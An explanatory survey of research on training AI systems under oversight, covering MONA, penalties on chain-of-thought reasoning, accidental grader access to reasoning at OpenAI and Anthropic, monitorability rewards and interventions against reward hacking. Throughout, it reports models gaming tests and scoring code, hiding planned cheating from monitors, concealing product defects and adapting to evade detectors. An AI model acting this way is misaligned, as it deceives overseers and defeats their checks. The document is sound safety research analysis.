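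### Whether the agent could still care about results

Byrnes agrees that this kind of training avoids reinforcing an AI for gaining money or influence that helps it at later steps. He objects that the AI may come to care about later steps anyway, because doing so helps it predict approval.

Suppose an AI is helping to plan a factory, and the overseer approves of steps that seem likely to get it built. The AI can't read the overseer's mind, but it can estimate whether a step would really help. This estimate helps it predict approval because the overseer's expectations are at least partly accurate. An AI that wants the factory built will therefore tend to propose steps the overseer likes, and training will reinforce its desire for the factory, even though that desire concerns events far beyond the next step.

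Training would discourage the AI from giving up some approval now to get what it wanted later. Byrnes accepts this, but argues that the AI might never face that choice in training. It might first face it in an unfamiliar situation, where a capable AI could do something irreversible before anyone corrected it. This is *goal misgeneralization*, in which an AI learns a goal that fits its training but leads it to do something unintended elsewhere.

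Byrnes assumes an AI that does a lot of planning within each step, using methods he expects future systems to have. If the AI thought only a little between proposals, he would worry less about hidden plans but would also doubt that it could do much useful work.

In *MONA three month later*, MONA's researchers concede that the method doesn't directly address goal misgeneralization, but suggest that it could help indirectly, for example by removing a reason for models to learn hidden reasoning. Farquhar and colleagues accept in their blog post that an agent might choose a step that commits its future selves to its own goals. They reply that MONA's rewards give the agent no incentive to do this, and that it won't necessarily happen.

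In a note, Byrnes records another reply from Karnofsky, who suggested that a preference that only roughly matches what the designer wants may do less harm under this kind of training than under training on results. Byrnes accepts that this may be true, but says it would only show that training on results is worse.

The experiments can't settle the disagreement. The language models took only two steps per task, and the agents on the grid were too simple to form the long-term preferences that worry Byrnes. He gives a reason to expect such preferences but doesn't estimate how strong they would be or how often they would override the wish for approval.

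### How much ability MONA gives up

Byrnes now rules out MONA mainly for another reason. In the discussion of *Behaviorist RL reward functions lead to scheming* (2025), he says he doesn't think it would produce a capable enough AI.

Byrnes's earlier post describes an AI that is designing an airplane and proposes asking a bolt supplier what temperature it uses to temper its steel. This might be an excellent question, but the overseer may not know enough about the design to tell. The AI has no reason to choose this proposal other than the overseer's approval, so the overseer has to be able to pick it out from perhaps a thousand similar proposals that wouldn't help, rather than just find it reasonable. He thinks an overseer could do this reliably only by redoing much of the project.

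Farquhar and colleagues agree that MONA may have a drawback. Their example is "Move 37", which DeepMind's AlphaGo played against the Go champion Lee Sedol. Top players first thought it was a blunder and later recognised it as brilliant. MONA would probably not have taught AlphaGo to play it, because no human overseer would have seen its value in advance. In early 2025, Farquhar and colleagues didn't recommend MONA for the systems of the time, which they thought developers could still monitor and correct in other ways.

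They also proved that MONA can do better than imitation. If the approval correctly estimates how well an expert would do after each action, the trained agent will do at least as well as the expert. But the overseer in the bolt example can't make correct estimates, so the proof doesn't cover that case.

For simpler tasks, an imperfect overseer may be good enough. Shah gives the example of an agent booking a restaurant table. An inattentive overseer might mistakenly approve a click on the menu, but would then see where the agent was and approve going back. The agent would waste some time but could still make the booking. Shah also suggests letting the overseer see the immediate effect of each action, which should prevent many silly mistakes at little risk.

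In the coding and loan experiments, the designers wanted MONA to give up the extra reward because it came from exploits. The experiments didn't include a task where ordinary training finds a good strategy that the overseer can't foresee, so they don't show how much performance MONA would lose on such a task.

### Exploits within one step and misplaced approval

MONA does not prevent exploits that fit within one step. In the coding environment, some agents wrote programs that looked up the expected test answers, until the penalty for long programs meant that this no longer increased their reward. In conversation, a single flattering reply can earn a high rating. Farquhar and colleagues argue that such exploits are usually easier to detect than ones spread over many steps, and that the designer should choose steps small enough to judge accurately and to limit the damage any one step can do.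 For a very capable agent, the steps might have to be very small.

An overseer can also approve every step of a harmful plan because each one looks sensible. The agent has an incentive to make its steps look sensible, since MONA rewards it for whatever raises approval now. Letting the agent explain its proposals gives the overseer more information, but also gives the agent more chances to mislead them. Byrnes expects the explanations to become more elaborate during training, then subtly manipulative, and eventually false where the overseer can't check them. He considers this much less dangerous than training an AI to seek power in the outside world. But models exploited the same weakness in the step graders for mathematics.

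## Rewards and penalties on the written reasoning

The training methods described so far reward a model for good steps, but a developer can also penalise signs of bad intent. If a coding model writes that it plans to cheat, the developer can lower its reward for that attempt, hoping it will go back to the intended procedure of writing code that works.

### OpenAI's penalty for planning to cheat

*Detecting misbehavior in frontier reasoning models* (OpenAI, 2025) describes a test of this idea on a model in the same class as OpenAI's reasoning models o1 and o3-mini. The model received partly written programs and had to make them pass all their unit tests, which are short automatic checks on individual parts of a program. The model alternated between reasoning and actions, such as opening or editing a file.

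At first, OpenAI only monitored the model in training, using another model, GPT-4o. GPT-4o caught far more cheating when it could read the chain of thought as well as the actions. The model in training often wrote plainly that it was going to cheat. It also found two exploits that worked in nearly all its training tasks, and staff fixed the underlying bugs after noticing each one.

OpenAI then reduced the model's reward whenever its chain of thought triggered the monitor. The model cheated less and completed more tasks honestly than one trained without the penalty. But it still cheated, and the monitor missed almost all of that cheating because the model's reasoning no longer showed what it was going to do.

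A penalty can have both effects because, like the imperfect check in the earlier example, it lowers the reward only for the cheating it catches. Suppose honest attempts succeed 60% of the time, cheating succeeds 95% of the time, and the penalty for revealing a plan to cheat is 0.5. Open cheating then gets an average reward of 0.45, less than the 0.6 for honest work, but cheating without revealing the plan still gets 0.95. On a harder task, where honest attempts succeed only 20% of the time, even open cheating gets more reward than honest work.

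In the penalty experiment, OpenAI let the monitor read the chain of thought but not the actions, to study the effect of supervising the reasoning alone. OpenAI says the concealed cheating in its example was possible only because of this restriction. An overseer who also read the model's edits to the code would have had a better chance of catching it.

OpenAI recommended that developers of frontier models not apply strong pressure directly to the chain of thought. It accepted that light pressure can make a model more capable and better aligned, but warned that developers would find it hard to tell when the model had started hiding its intentions. If a developer doesn't want users to see unfiltered reasoning, a separate model can summarise it.

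### When approved reasoning can also be true

Training on the chain of thought doesn't always lead to concealed reasoning. In some experiments models learned to conceal, and in others their reasoning stayed readable. In March 2026, researchers at Google DeepMind, some of whom had worked on MONA, proposed a way to predict the result before training. They split the reward into two parts:

total reward = output reward + reasoning reward

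The output reward depends only on the final output, such as whether the code passes its tests, and it affects the work the model has to do to produce a good output. The reasoning reward depends only on the text of the chain of thought and affects what the model writes. OpenAI's penalty is a negative reasoning reward. The researchers assume that the chain of thought starts out transparent, because current models reason in human language and usually write down the critical steps of a hard problem. They then consider whether it can stay transparent under these rewards.

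The rewards are *in conflict* if text that earns a high reasoning reward can't describe the work needed for a high output reward. The researchers' main example is a coding model that has to cheat to pass its tests but loses reward for reasoning about cheating. To earn both rewards, it must write harmless text while working out the cheat in some other way.

The rewards are *orthogonal* if some text would earn a high reasoning reward and also describe the work accurately. For example, under a reward for writing only in capital letters, a model that plans to cheat can still write out that plan in capitals, so the monitor gets the same information.

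The reward on the reasoning and the reward on the output are *aligned* if writing text that earns a high reasoning reward makes the model do work that also improves its output. Rewards for sound steps in a derivation are supposed to work this way, because the model has to reason correctly to write a sound derivation and is then more likely to get the right answer.

Whether a penalty on the reasoning conflicts with the output reward depends on what the model can do as well as on the rewards. OpenAI's penalty conflicted with the output reward on tasks that the model could pass only by cheating. When the model could solve a task honestly, reasoning that didn't mention cheating could be true. This may be why the penalty produced both more honest solutions and more concealed cheating.

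The researchers tested the framework in two environments. In one, the model follows a series of coin flips and reports the final state. If the coin starts as heads and the instructions are flip, keep, flip, flip, the successive states are tails, tails, heads, tails. A model can write these in capitals without making them harder to follow. But a penalty on length conflicted with the output reward, because it pushed the model into abbreviations so ambiguous that a reader could no longer tell what it was tracking. This penalty was unrelated to bad behaviour, and a developer might use a similar one just to save money.

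The other environment was a coding task that involved inserting a backdoor (a hidden way into a program), and the monitor looked for reasoning about the backdoor. In both environments, the researchers trained models on different pairs of rewards, using both ordinary reinforcement learning and a version that takes place within the prompt.

The predictions about harm were correct. Monitorability collapsed when the rewards conflicted and stayed high when they were orthogonal or aligned. Conflicting rewards were also much harder for models to learn from. The researchers think this is because models have a strong tendency to reason transparently, which only strong pressure overcomes. If so, some earlier experiments may have found no concealment because the pressure was too weak.

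The framework also predicts that aligned rewards will make reasoning easier to monitor, but the experiments did not establish this. Monitorability stayed high under both aligned and orthogonal rewards, and reasoning that is already transparent has little room to improve.

### What this implies for forcing a procedure

Rewarding a model for writing out the steps of a chosen method adds a reasoning reward to training. According to the framework, this won't harm monitoring if the approved text can truthfully describe what earns the output reward. A reward for writing valid A\* traces would usually meet this condition in a maze, since running A\* finds the shortest path. But suppose a bug in the maze program lets the model walk through a wall, and the output reward goes to the shortest route the program accepts. That route now goes through the wall, and no valid A\* trace can describe how to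 find it. The model would earn the most by writing a valid A\* trace and then taking the illegal route.

The designer in this example would have classified the rewards as aligned because they didn't know about the bug. To apply the test reliably, a designer needs to know everything that earns the output reward, including exploits nobody has found yet, and what earns the reasoning reward. The step grader that gave perfect scores for a single sentence with no mathematics was not an aligned reward, even if its designers meant it to be.

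The condition for orthogonal rewards is also rather weak, since it requires only that some truthful text earns a high reward, and untrue texts may earn just as much. The framework relies on the model's existing tendency towards transparency to favour the truthful text, and this tendency may matter less as models need written reasoning for fewer tasks. The researchers say they are mainly concerned with work that a model does in its chain of thought, so their framework has little bearing on cases like Claude's addition, where the explanation came after the answer.

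*Should We Train Against (CoT) Monitors?* tentatively favours training on more signs of misbehaviour. The essay argues that developers already train on imperfect signs of good behaviour, such as a judge's opinion that an answer looks helpful, and that current models have turned out fairly well aligned. It suggests that training against monitors may be safe if they are strong and varied enough. But it accepts an objection it quotes from Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early writer on AI risk, that training against a detector of bad thoughts produces partly better thoughts and partly bad thoughts that are harder to detect.

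The essay's compromise is to train on some detectors and keep others for evaluation. OpenAI's experiment supports holding some back. The researchers knew that the penalised model was still cheating only because they could identify cheating without the monitor it had trained against.

### Graders that saw the reasoning by accident

Even developers who try to keep the chain of thought out of the reward can expose it to graders by accident. In 2026, OpenAI disclosed that some of the models grading its reinforcement learning had been able to read the reasoning of the models in training. It discovered this by building a system to detect such cases and running it on past training. Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, saw a draft of OpenAI's analysis. Its *A review of "Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL"* examined the evidence that the mistake had done little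 harm. For GPT-5.4 Thinking, the affected grader had scored 1.5% of the model's attempts.

OpenAI compared the grader's scores with and without access to the reasoning and found no easily measured difference. It also measured monitorability during the affected stages of training, and the score stayed fairly constant. It repeated the training for another model, GPT-5.4 Instant, and found the monitorability score unaffected, but it did not repeat the training for GPT-5.4 Thinking. It also trained models under deliberate pressure on their reasoning to see how much pressure it took to change that reasoning. All but one of these experiments put more attempts under pressure than the accident had in any released model, and the properties OpenAI measured did not change substantially.

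Redwood Research mostly agreed with OpenAI. It said the investigation had removed about 80% of the extra concern it would otherwise have had about deploying these models. The evidence rules out a large effect on the grader, but a small one could still matter over a very long training run. Two versions of a grader with slightly different prompts might disagree 3% of the time even if neither could see the reasoning, and that disagreement would hide an effect on 1% of scores.

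Redwood Research's review gave a hypothetical example in which a model mentions a goal of gaining power in 0.1% of the attempts that the affected grader scores, and the grader lowers the reward only for those. The model might learn to leave out such remarks while the rest of its reasoning, and so its monitorability score, stays the same. The penalized attempts would be about 15 in every million of all attempts (the review's figure is ten times higher because of an arithmetic error). But Redwood Research thinks the training of a leading model may be so long that even this fraction could exceed the training in most studies of how concealment develops. Outsiders can't check this because OpenAI does not publish the amount of training, and the corrected figure makes the argument somewhat weaker.

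Redwood Research estimated a probability of about 3% that the accident had suppressed mentions of concerning goals. It thought that even if this had happened, the chain of thought would probably still reveal an attempt to do something damaging. Overseers would lose early evidence that a model had bad goals. An overseer who only wants to stop harmful actions could tolerate that loss more easily than one who wants to find out whether the model's training has gone wrong.

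Anthropic made similar mistakes. In December 2025, it added a note to the system card for Claude Opus 4.5 saying that it had continued its practice of not training on the chain of thought (Anthropic, 2025). In April 2026, Anthropic reported that a technical error had given the reward code access to the reasoning in about 8% of the reinforcement learning episodes for Claude Mythos Preview. The error affected office tasks, tasks that used a computer's graphical interface, and a small set of science and engineering tasks. It had also affected Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Sonnet 4.6. Anthropic said it didn't know whether the error had significantly changed Mythos Preview's reasoning.

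Redwood Research's *Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT, demonstrating inadequate processes* lists two earlier cases. One affected less than 0.01% of the samples for Opus 4.6, but these came near the end of training, when they might have had more influence. The other, with Claude Opus 4, seems to have happened because Anthropic's priorities were unclear. Redwood Research estimated that someone who knew what to look for could have found the 8% error in a few hours by inspecting 100 random inputs to the reward code. A more thorough test is to change only the reasoning in a sample of attempts and see whether the reward changes. In the same article, Redwood Research praised OpenAI for apparently avoiding this problem, but OpenAI later disclosed its own accident.

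Anthropic kept finding new leaks. Zvi Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Risk Report*, quotes the company's August estimates of how many training episodes had exposed the reasoning:

| Model | Episodes affected |
|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.2% |
| Claude Mythos Preview | 5.1% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 1.4% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 0.27% |
| Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 | 2.7% |

The estimate for Mythos Preview is lower than April's 8%, perhaps because Anthropic counted differently. Anthropic admitted that it had believed almost all the leaks were fixed and then found more. According to Mowshowitz, Anthropic now thinks the exposure made Mythos Preview substantially harder to monitor. The evidence comes from SHADE-Arena, a test in which a model tries to carry out a secret side task without a monitor noticing. Anthropic did not find that the model's reasoning had become less faithful.

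OpenAI found no clear harm from its accident, while Anthropic found harm in at least one model. The companies used different tests, and their graders may have responded to the reasoning in different ways, so these results don't establish a safe level of exposure between 1.5% and 5%. Nobody designed these reasoning rewards, so it's hard to say whether they were aligned with the output rewards or in conflict with them.

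The effects can also pass from one model to the next, so a developer who fixes every grader today may still be training on reasoning that earlier graders shaped. Anthropic trains new models partly on transcripts from earlier ones, in a chain that goes back to models that had some incentive to keep harmful content out of their reasoning. Redwood Research raises the same concern about OpenAI's models.

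### How rewards on outputs reach the reasoning

Even if no grader sees the reasoning, rewarding outputs can change it. One mechanism is *spillover*, in which habits learned for the output carry over to the chain of thought, because the same weights produce both. If training teaches a model to sound careful and inoffensive in its answers, its reasoning may start to sound that way too. Redwood Research suspects that spillover has affected Anthropic's models more than the accidents did. It believes that these models don't distinguish strongly between reasoning and output, and that they reveal significantly less of their reasoning than OpenAI's models do.

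The other mechanism is that reinforcement learning usually strengthens a whole high-scoring attempt, including the reasoning before the output. Reasoning that tends to lead to high-scoring outputs therefore becomes more common, even though no grader has read it.

In an invented example, a model takes a forbidden shortcut and then writes a report, and the grader sees only the report. The model admits the shortcut in the report 30% of the time when its reasoning mentions it, and 10% of the time when its reasoning doesn't. If the reward is 0 for an admission and 1 otherwise, the average reward is 0.7 for attempts that mention the shortcut in the reasoning and 0.9 for the rest. Training will therefore favour reasoning that leaves out the shortcut, even though the model takes it every time.

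Rewards that depend only on a model's outputs can also leave its reasoning uninformative if they favour something other than the stated task. Yan and Hewitt (2026) trained models on such rewards in *Reward Misspecification Degrades Chain-of-Thought Monitorability*, and the chain-of-thought monitor flagged only 18% of the resulting reward hacking on average.

Some common training settings may have a similar effect. Golechha, Black and Bloom, at AISI, trained models in a coding environment, telling them about certain exploits and asking them not to use them. The models learned to use the exploits anyway. In a run with a KL penalty, which discourages a model from drifting too far from how it wrote before training, the reasoning no longer matched the cheating in the output, whereas it did in a run without the penalty. A possible explanation is that the original model would have reasoned about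 following the instructions, so the penalty favoured such reasoning while the output reward favoured cheating. In DeepMind's terms, the penalty and the reward would be in conflict. The evidence is a comparison of two training runs, which the researchers call preliminary.

A ban on training against the chain of thought therefore isn't enough to protect it. Redwood Research makes this point to activists and AI company staff who might focus on such a ban.

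### Rewarding reasoning that predicts the output

If ordinary training can make reasoning less informative, a developer might try to reverse this, most obviously by rewarding a model for admitting what influenced it. *Learning to Be Monitored* (2026) describes a reward of this kind. Researchers add something to a prompt that may sway the model. One call to a fixed language model judges whether the answer was swayed, and another judges whether the reasoning admits it. The reward is highest when the answer was swayed and the reasoning admits it. There is no reward when the answer wasn't swayed and the reasoning makes no such admission. Taken alone, this reward therefore favors giving in and admitting it over resisting. It also depends on a particular judge, which the model might learn to satisfy.

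In *Monitorability Is Trainable*, Anwar, Bakker and colleagues (2026) reward reasoning for being informative about the output, without prescribing the reasoning's content. They use no monitor and no labels of good or bad behaviour. The idea comes from *mutual information*, a measure of how much knowing one thing reduces uncertainty about another. Here, that is how much the chain of thought helps to predict the output once the prompt is known.

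To estimate this, the researchers let the model make several attempts at the same prompt. They then calculate how probable each output would be after the reasoning from each attempt. The reward for an attempt is

(1 ÷ length of output) × [log P(output after its own reasoning) − log average P(output after each attempt's reasoning)]

P is the probability the model assigns to the output. Suppose there are four attempts, and a one-token answer has a probability of 0.8 after its own reasoning and 0.2, 0.1 and 0.1 after the reasoning from the other three. The average of the four is 0.3, so the reward is log(0.8 ÷ 0.3), or about 0.98 with natural logarithms. If the answer were equally probable after all four, as it would be if the reasoning were vague enough to precede any answer, the reward would be log 1, or 0.

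The model might increase this reward by inventing a private code, such as starting its reasoning with "Well" before one answer and "So" before another. Anwar and colleagues discourage this by limiting how far training can change the outputs that follow a given piece of reasoning, so a word that was unrelated to the answer can't easily become a signal for it. They also concentrate the reward on the less informative attempts, so the model gains nothing by making its clearest reasoning even clearer.

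The reasoning can become more informative in two ways, and the reward doesn't favour either. A model that was hiding a cheat may start to reveal it, which the researchers call *revelation*. Or the model may switch to different reasoning that leads to different behaviour, which they call *replacement*.

One experiment started with Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a small model already trained to pass visible programming tests while evading a monitor of its reasoning. Hidden tests distinguished real solutions from cheats. The table gives the results of further training.

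| Further training | Attempts that cheat | Real solutions | Cheats the monitor catches | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 86.3% | 11.2% | 1.4% | 2.9% |
| Full method | 26.6% | 48.6% | 37.4% | 3.9% |
| Without the limit on changing outputs | 10.7% | 20.7% | 54.5% | 20.1% |
| Reward for longer reasoning | 64.4% | 26.5% | 3.9% | 3.0% |

With the full method, undetected cheating fell from about 85% of attempts to about 17%, mainly because the model cheated less rather than because the monitor caught more. The monitor still missed nearly two thirds of the remaining cheats. The researchers combined reasoning from one stage of training with code-writing from another, and found that the improvement came mainly from the reasoning. The original model could already write correct code after suitable reasoning, and training made such reasoning more common.

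The method worked better on a customer-support model that had learned from invented documents to conceal product defects. Some of the documents described a monitor and a threat to shut the model down. Nobody had penalised this model's reasoning or shown it examples of concealment. Further training reduced its denials of real defects from 55.6% to 24.5%, and the share of denials that the monitor caught rose from 39.5% to 93.1%.

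Anwar and colleagues also shortened another model's reasoning by rewarding brevity, then tried to restore the information a monitor would need. On a set of science questions, their method recovered 56% of the lost monitorability while keeping 80% of the reduction in length. On mathematics competition problems, it recovered only 24%. A simple reward for longer reasoning did about as well in this experiment, though not in the others.

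The method also helped models with undamaged reasoning. On three sets of harmful requests, a monitor reading partial reasoning became better at predicting whether the answer would be safe. Its balanced accuracy, the average of its accuracy on safe and unsafe answers, rose from 64–68% to 70–75%. The reasoning became slightly shorter, so extra text doesn't explain the improvement. The model also became less likely to write a plan to comply with a harmful request and then give a safe answer.

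A model could make its reasoning more informative by copying the final answer into it. The researchers removed any copies they could detect, and the improvements hardly changed. They also tested faithfulness by cutting the reasoning short and measuring how much this changed the output. After training, the reasoning influenced the output more and agreed with it more often on the programming and customer-support tasks, but its influence did not increase on the harmful requests. In a related test on science questions, further training of the model with shortened reasoning raised the share of traces with at least one passage that clearly affected the answer from 37% to 42%, a difference well within the uncertainty of the estimates.

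Under the reward's formula, an honest admission of cheating would earn nothing if the model would cheat in the same way whatever it wrote first, because the output would then be equally probable after every attempt's reasoning. The reward also doesn't ensure that people can understand the reasoning, because it uses the model's own predictions to measure how informative the text is.

Anwar and colleagues don't yet know whether the improvements persist after further training or under attempts to evade a monitor. They also didn't test agents that work over many steps, where generating and scoring alternative continuations would take much more compute.

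## Shortcuts left open, penalised, removed or permitted in training

Rewarding or penalising a model's reasoning leaves the shortcut in place. A designer who knows about a shortcut can also remove it, penalise the model for using it, or discard the attempts that used it. Less obviously, the designer can tell the model during training that it may use the shortcut. The natural baseline for comparing these options is doing nothing.

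### Rewards for something other than the stated task

Yan and Hewitt, whose monitor caught only 18% of reward hacking, trained three open models with 20 to 120 billion parameters on three tasks. Each prompt stated what the model was supposed to do. One copy of each model was trained with a true reward, which matched the prompt, and another with a false reward, which didn't.

| Task stated in the prompt | True reward | False reward |
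|---|---|---|
| Follow an instruction within a word limit | 1 for staying within the limit | 1 for exceeding it |
| Fairly score two answers that people liked equally, one by Gemini and one by Claude | Highest for 0.5 each | Highest for 0.9 to Gemini |
| Write code that passes all the tests | 1 for passing all ten | 1 for passing at least one but not all |

The models had to learn the reward's rule by trial and error. By the end of training, those trained with the false reward hacked in 87% of their attempts on average, and those trained with the true reward in 5%. The 5% comes entirely from coding, where an honest attempt that fails one test looks the same as a hack. With the false reward, the hacking rate was at least 93% on the first two tasks and 59 to 67% on coding.

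The monitor, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna, read the prompt and the chain of thought but not the output. On the first task, some outputs were three times the length limit, while the reasoning was mainly about staying within it. On the second task, the reasoning rarely mentioned a preference for Gemini. In some of the coding runs, the reasoning shrank to phrases like "Output code". The monitor did better when the reasoning included a draft of the program, because it could check the draft for mistakes.

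Nobody had penalised this reasoning. Yan and Hewitt's explanation is that the models mostly reason about whatever the prompt asks for, and training can change their outputs without changing what they reason about. This can happen even when the prompt doesn't contradict the reward: the reasoning was on average about as hard to monitor after they deleted the word limit from the prompt.

They also took reasoning from the models trained to exceed the limit and had the original, untrained model write the answers. They had set the limit so that the original model would rarely exceed it, but with this reasoning it did so 85 to 93% of the time. Much of the reasoning just listed many topics to cover, which is enough to produce a long answer. So the reasoning did influence the output, as a faithful trace should, but reading it didn't let the monitor predict that the model would break the limit.

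The false rewards were harsher than most real flaws in training tasks, because an answer within the word limit got no reward, whereas a coding task with a loophole usually still rewards honest solutions. The 87% figure is therefore a poor guide to how often models hack in ordinary training. The monitor's task was also artificially hard, because anyone who could see the output could simply have counted the words.

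### Training a model to state its reward

Yan and Hewitt then tried to make the reasoning more informative without using knowledge of the true reward or the hack. Their method, *reward description training*, needs two training runs. During the first, they saved the model's attempts at 50 separate prompts every ten steps, along with the rewards. They picked the five prompts whose rewards varied most and asked another model, GPT-5.6 Terra, to propose eight descriptions of what the reward favoured. They tried each description in the original model's prompt and kept the one that raised the model's reward most. One of the resulting descriptions said that the reward favoured Gemini's answer regardless of quality.

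For the second run, they started again from the original model and generated half of its attempts at each prompt with the description and half without. They then trained the model on all of these attempts as if the description had never been there, so that it would learn to bring up the reward by itself. Nearly every attempt made with the description mentioned the reward, whether it scored well or badly, so they needed the other half to supply attempts that didn't mention it for comparison.

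The monitor now flagged 85% of hacks instead of 18%. Yan and Hewitt also used two scores from 0 to 1 that count false alarms against the monitor. The first measures whether the reasoning reveals that a particular attempt will hack, and it rose from 0.13 to 0.37. The second measures whether the reasoning reveals which reward the model was trained on, and it rose from 0.17 to 0.59.

The models still hacked in 79% of attempts, down from 87%, and most of that drop came from one model on the word-limit task. Some models now wrote that they needed to produce a buggy solution. An overseer can treat this as a warning, but it doesn't bring the model any closer to using the intended procedure.

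False alarms also increased. On the judging task, the monitor flagged models trained with the true reward because they had learned to say they should give equal scores regardless of quality, which sounds like cheating though the designers wanted this. On coding, some false alarms came from how the researchers defined a hack. If a model planned to fail some tests but failed all of them, the attempt didn't count as a hack, so correctly spotting the plan counted as a false alarm.

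The description may help the designer more than it helps the model. A designer who reads that the reward favours Gemini's answers regardless of quality knows what the flaw is and can correct it before the second run.

### Removing a loophole or penalising its use

Wong, Engels and Nanda (2026), in *Designing Effective Monitor-Based Interventions for Mitigating Reward Hacking During RL*, compared these two responses. They trained Qwen3-4B, a small model, on programming problems with its written reasoning turned off. They told the model in the prompt that a function called run_tests would evaluate its code. If the model wrote its own function with that name, the new function replaced the real one, and even a wrong solution could pass. They either removed this loophole completely or left it open and penalised the model whenever a detector flagged an attempt to use it. They repeated each experiment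 ten times, with the training data in a different order each time.

With the loophole open and no detector, all ten runs ended in reward hacking, meaning that hacks outnumbered correct solutions. When the loophole was removed, the model got better at solving problems. The researchers tried two detectors, a larger language model that read the code and a small classifier that read the model's internal activity. With either detector, most runs still ended in hacking. On new problems where hacking was impossible, models trained against the language-model detector solved slightly more than before training, and those trained against the classifier solved slightly fewer. Both solved far fewer than models trained without the loophole.

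The penalties failed largely because the models adapted to the detectors. In three runs examined closely, the judge's accuracy fell by 43%. The accuracy of three other judges, not used in training, fell by 30 to 34% on the same attempts. This is a problem for the proposal to train on some detectors and keep others for evaluation, because a model that learns to evade one judge may also evade similar ones.

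A detector's accuracy before training was a poor guide to how well it worked. To separate accuracy from the model's ability to adapt to the detector, Wong and colleagues simulated detectors by randomly flipping some of the true labels, since a model can't learn to exploit random mistakes. Simulated detectors with 70% or 90% accuracy did at least as well as real ones that had been equally or more accurate before training.

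The rewards help explain why the 90% detector worked. Code that ran earned 0.5 and passing the tests earned another 3.0, so an undetected hack earned 3.5. When hacking began to spread, the model was solving about 35% of problems honestly. Wong and colleagues put the expected reward at 0.8 for hacking and about 1.25 for trying to solve the problem. A penalty of 3.0 gives both figures:

hacking = 3.5 − 0.9 × 3.0 = 0.8

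trying = 0.5 + 0.35 × 3.0 − 0.1 × 3.0 = 1.25

The last term accounts for false alarms, which penalise honest attempts too. By the same arithmetic, hacking and trying honestly would yield the same reward at a detector accuracy of about 82.5%. At 70%, hacking would yield 1.4 and trying 0.65. A designer who relies on a penalty therefore needs a detector whose accuracy starts well above 82.5% and stays there while the model adapts.

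A larger penalty lowers the break-even accuracy, but it also makes more of the model's reward depend on satisfying the detector. Stronger penalties suppressed hacking better. In the strongest setting, though, 40% of runs ended with a model that gave only wrong answers.

Easier problems also reduced hacking. The original model solved about 20% of the standard problems and 49% of an easier set. With no detector, 100% of the runs on the standard set ended in hacking, compared with 60% on the easier set. Hacking also began about 70 steps later on average on the easier set. Extending the easier runs from 400 to 800 steps made little difference, so the easier problems apparently did more than delay the hacking. Wong and colleagues think that frequent rewards for correct solutions keep the model from drifting towards hacks. The training method may also contribute, since it compares attempts with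 one another and a hack gains little when most of the others are correct.

### What removal means outside programming

A small change to the task removed the programming loophole. In another of Wong and colleagues' tasks, the shortcut came from how the reward was weighted. The model wrote short biographies of famous people and earned points for detail (the number of factual claims), correctness (the share of claims that Wikipedia supported) and quality. In the hackable version, detail counted double, and the model learned to invent dates, places and awards. The repaired version weighted all three equally. The table gives the average scores, from 0 to 1, on new biographies.

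| Training | Detail | Correctness | Quality |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.30 | 0.23 | 0.47 |
| Detail counts double | 0.96 | 0.11 | 0.39 |
| Same, with a penalty from the first judge | 0.93 | 0.09 | 0.33 |
| Same, with a penalty from an improved judge | 0.40 | 0.32 | 0.55 |
| Equal weights | 0.37 | 0.49 | 0.54 |

The improved setup replaced some of the hardest subjects with easier ones and used a more capable judge, which flagged more attempts. It removed the invented detail about as well as repairing the reward did, but about a third fewer of the claims were correct.

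In the third task, the model answered patients' medical questions. It received a reward of 1 for agreeing with a physician's answer and 0.5 for a wrong answer that agreed with the patient's own suggestion. Half of the suggestions were right, so a model that always agreed with the patient would average 0.75, probably more than this small model could get by trying to answer hard questions correctly. The researchers could fix this task by giving no credit for wrong answers. But that credit stands in for a biased judge, and a developer who trains on such a judge's scores could not remove the bias by deleting one line of code.

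*Mitigating Reward Hacking with RL Training Interventions*, which describes the same programming and medical tasks, reports that its best interventions performed as well as training without a loophole. Wong and colleagues more cautiously report that none of their methods stopped the hacking completely without lowering performance, and they do not consider monitoring a substitute for careful task design. They tested only one small model, on loopholes they had built themselves.

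### Repairing the task instead of punishing the model

METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, gives similar advice in *Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking* (2025). It had found models rewriting its scoring code and copying stored answers. It suggested that when a monitor detects a hack in training, developers should patch the scoring function rather than punish the model. If the developer only patches the scoring function, the model gains nothing by hiding the hack from the monitor.

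METR's main reason was that a model may hide its hacking instead of stopping, as OpenAI's penalty experiment had shown. The hacks METR saw were blatant, and the models usually described them openly, which made them a useful warning that something had gone wrong in training. METR therefore argued that if all the hacking developers can detect disappears, they shouldn't be reassured and would need to look more carefully.

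METR called patching more robust but also more difficult. One difficulty is finding the hacks. METR compared two ways of searching one set of runs: checking unusually high scores by hand and asking another model to look for cheating. Together they found five hacks, but the manual check missed two of them and the model missed one. Developers can also have trouble telling a hack from a clever solution. If a program runs surprisingly fast, only someone who knows the field may be able to tell whether the speed comes from a real improvement or from a trick that works only on the test.

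Patching a task also can't undo what the model has already learned. If a model has used a shortcut thousands of times before anyone notices, the patch stops further rewards for the shortcut, but the developer may still need to go back to an earlier version of the model.

### Keeping only the honest attempts

A developer can leave a flagged attempt out of training instead of penalising it. Wong and colleagues also tried this. It put less pressure on the model to adapt to the classifier, but the model was still rewarded for hacks that the classifier missed. With the language-model judge, leaving attempts out worked no better than penalising them.

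A better filter may not solve the problem. In a 2025 experiment, a model learned to hack more from training data that contained no hacks. The researchers gave GPT-4o-mini simple programming problems and included the tests in the prompt. One test in each problem was wrong, so the model could pass them all only by writing a special case for the wrong one. The prompt told the model to pass the tests even if this meant special-casing, and it did so 28% of the time.

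The researchers sampled ten attempts at each problem and kept only honest solutions. After removing by hand two or three hacks that an automatic judge had missed, they had 146 examples. They then deleted the encouragement to special-case from the prompts and fine-tuned the model on the edited examples. On new problems of the same kind, the model hacked significantly more often than before, and nearly as much as a model fine-tuned entirely on hacks with the encouragement left in. Hacking decreased when they fine-tuned on the honest solutions with the encouragement left in.

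The written reasoning suggests why. The final programs were honest solutions, but the model mentioned the tests in half of the traces, stated an intention to pass them in 32%, and noticed that one was wrong in 20%. In one trace, the model had to find the smallest of three numbers. It saw that the expected answer was wrong, considered adding a workaround, and then wrote the correct program. Training on such examples teaches a model to think about satisfying the tests even when nobody has asked it to, which may lead it to hack them on a new problem.

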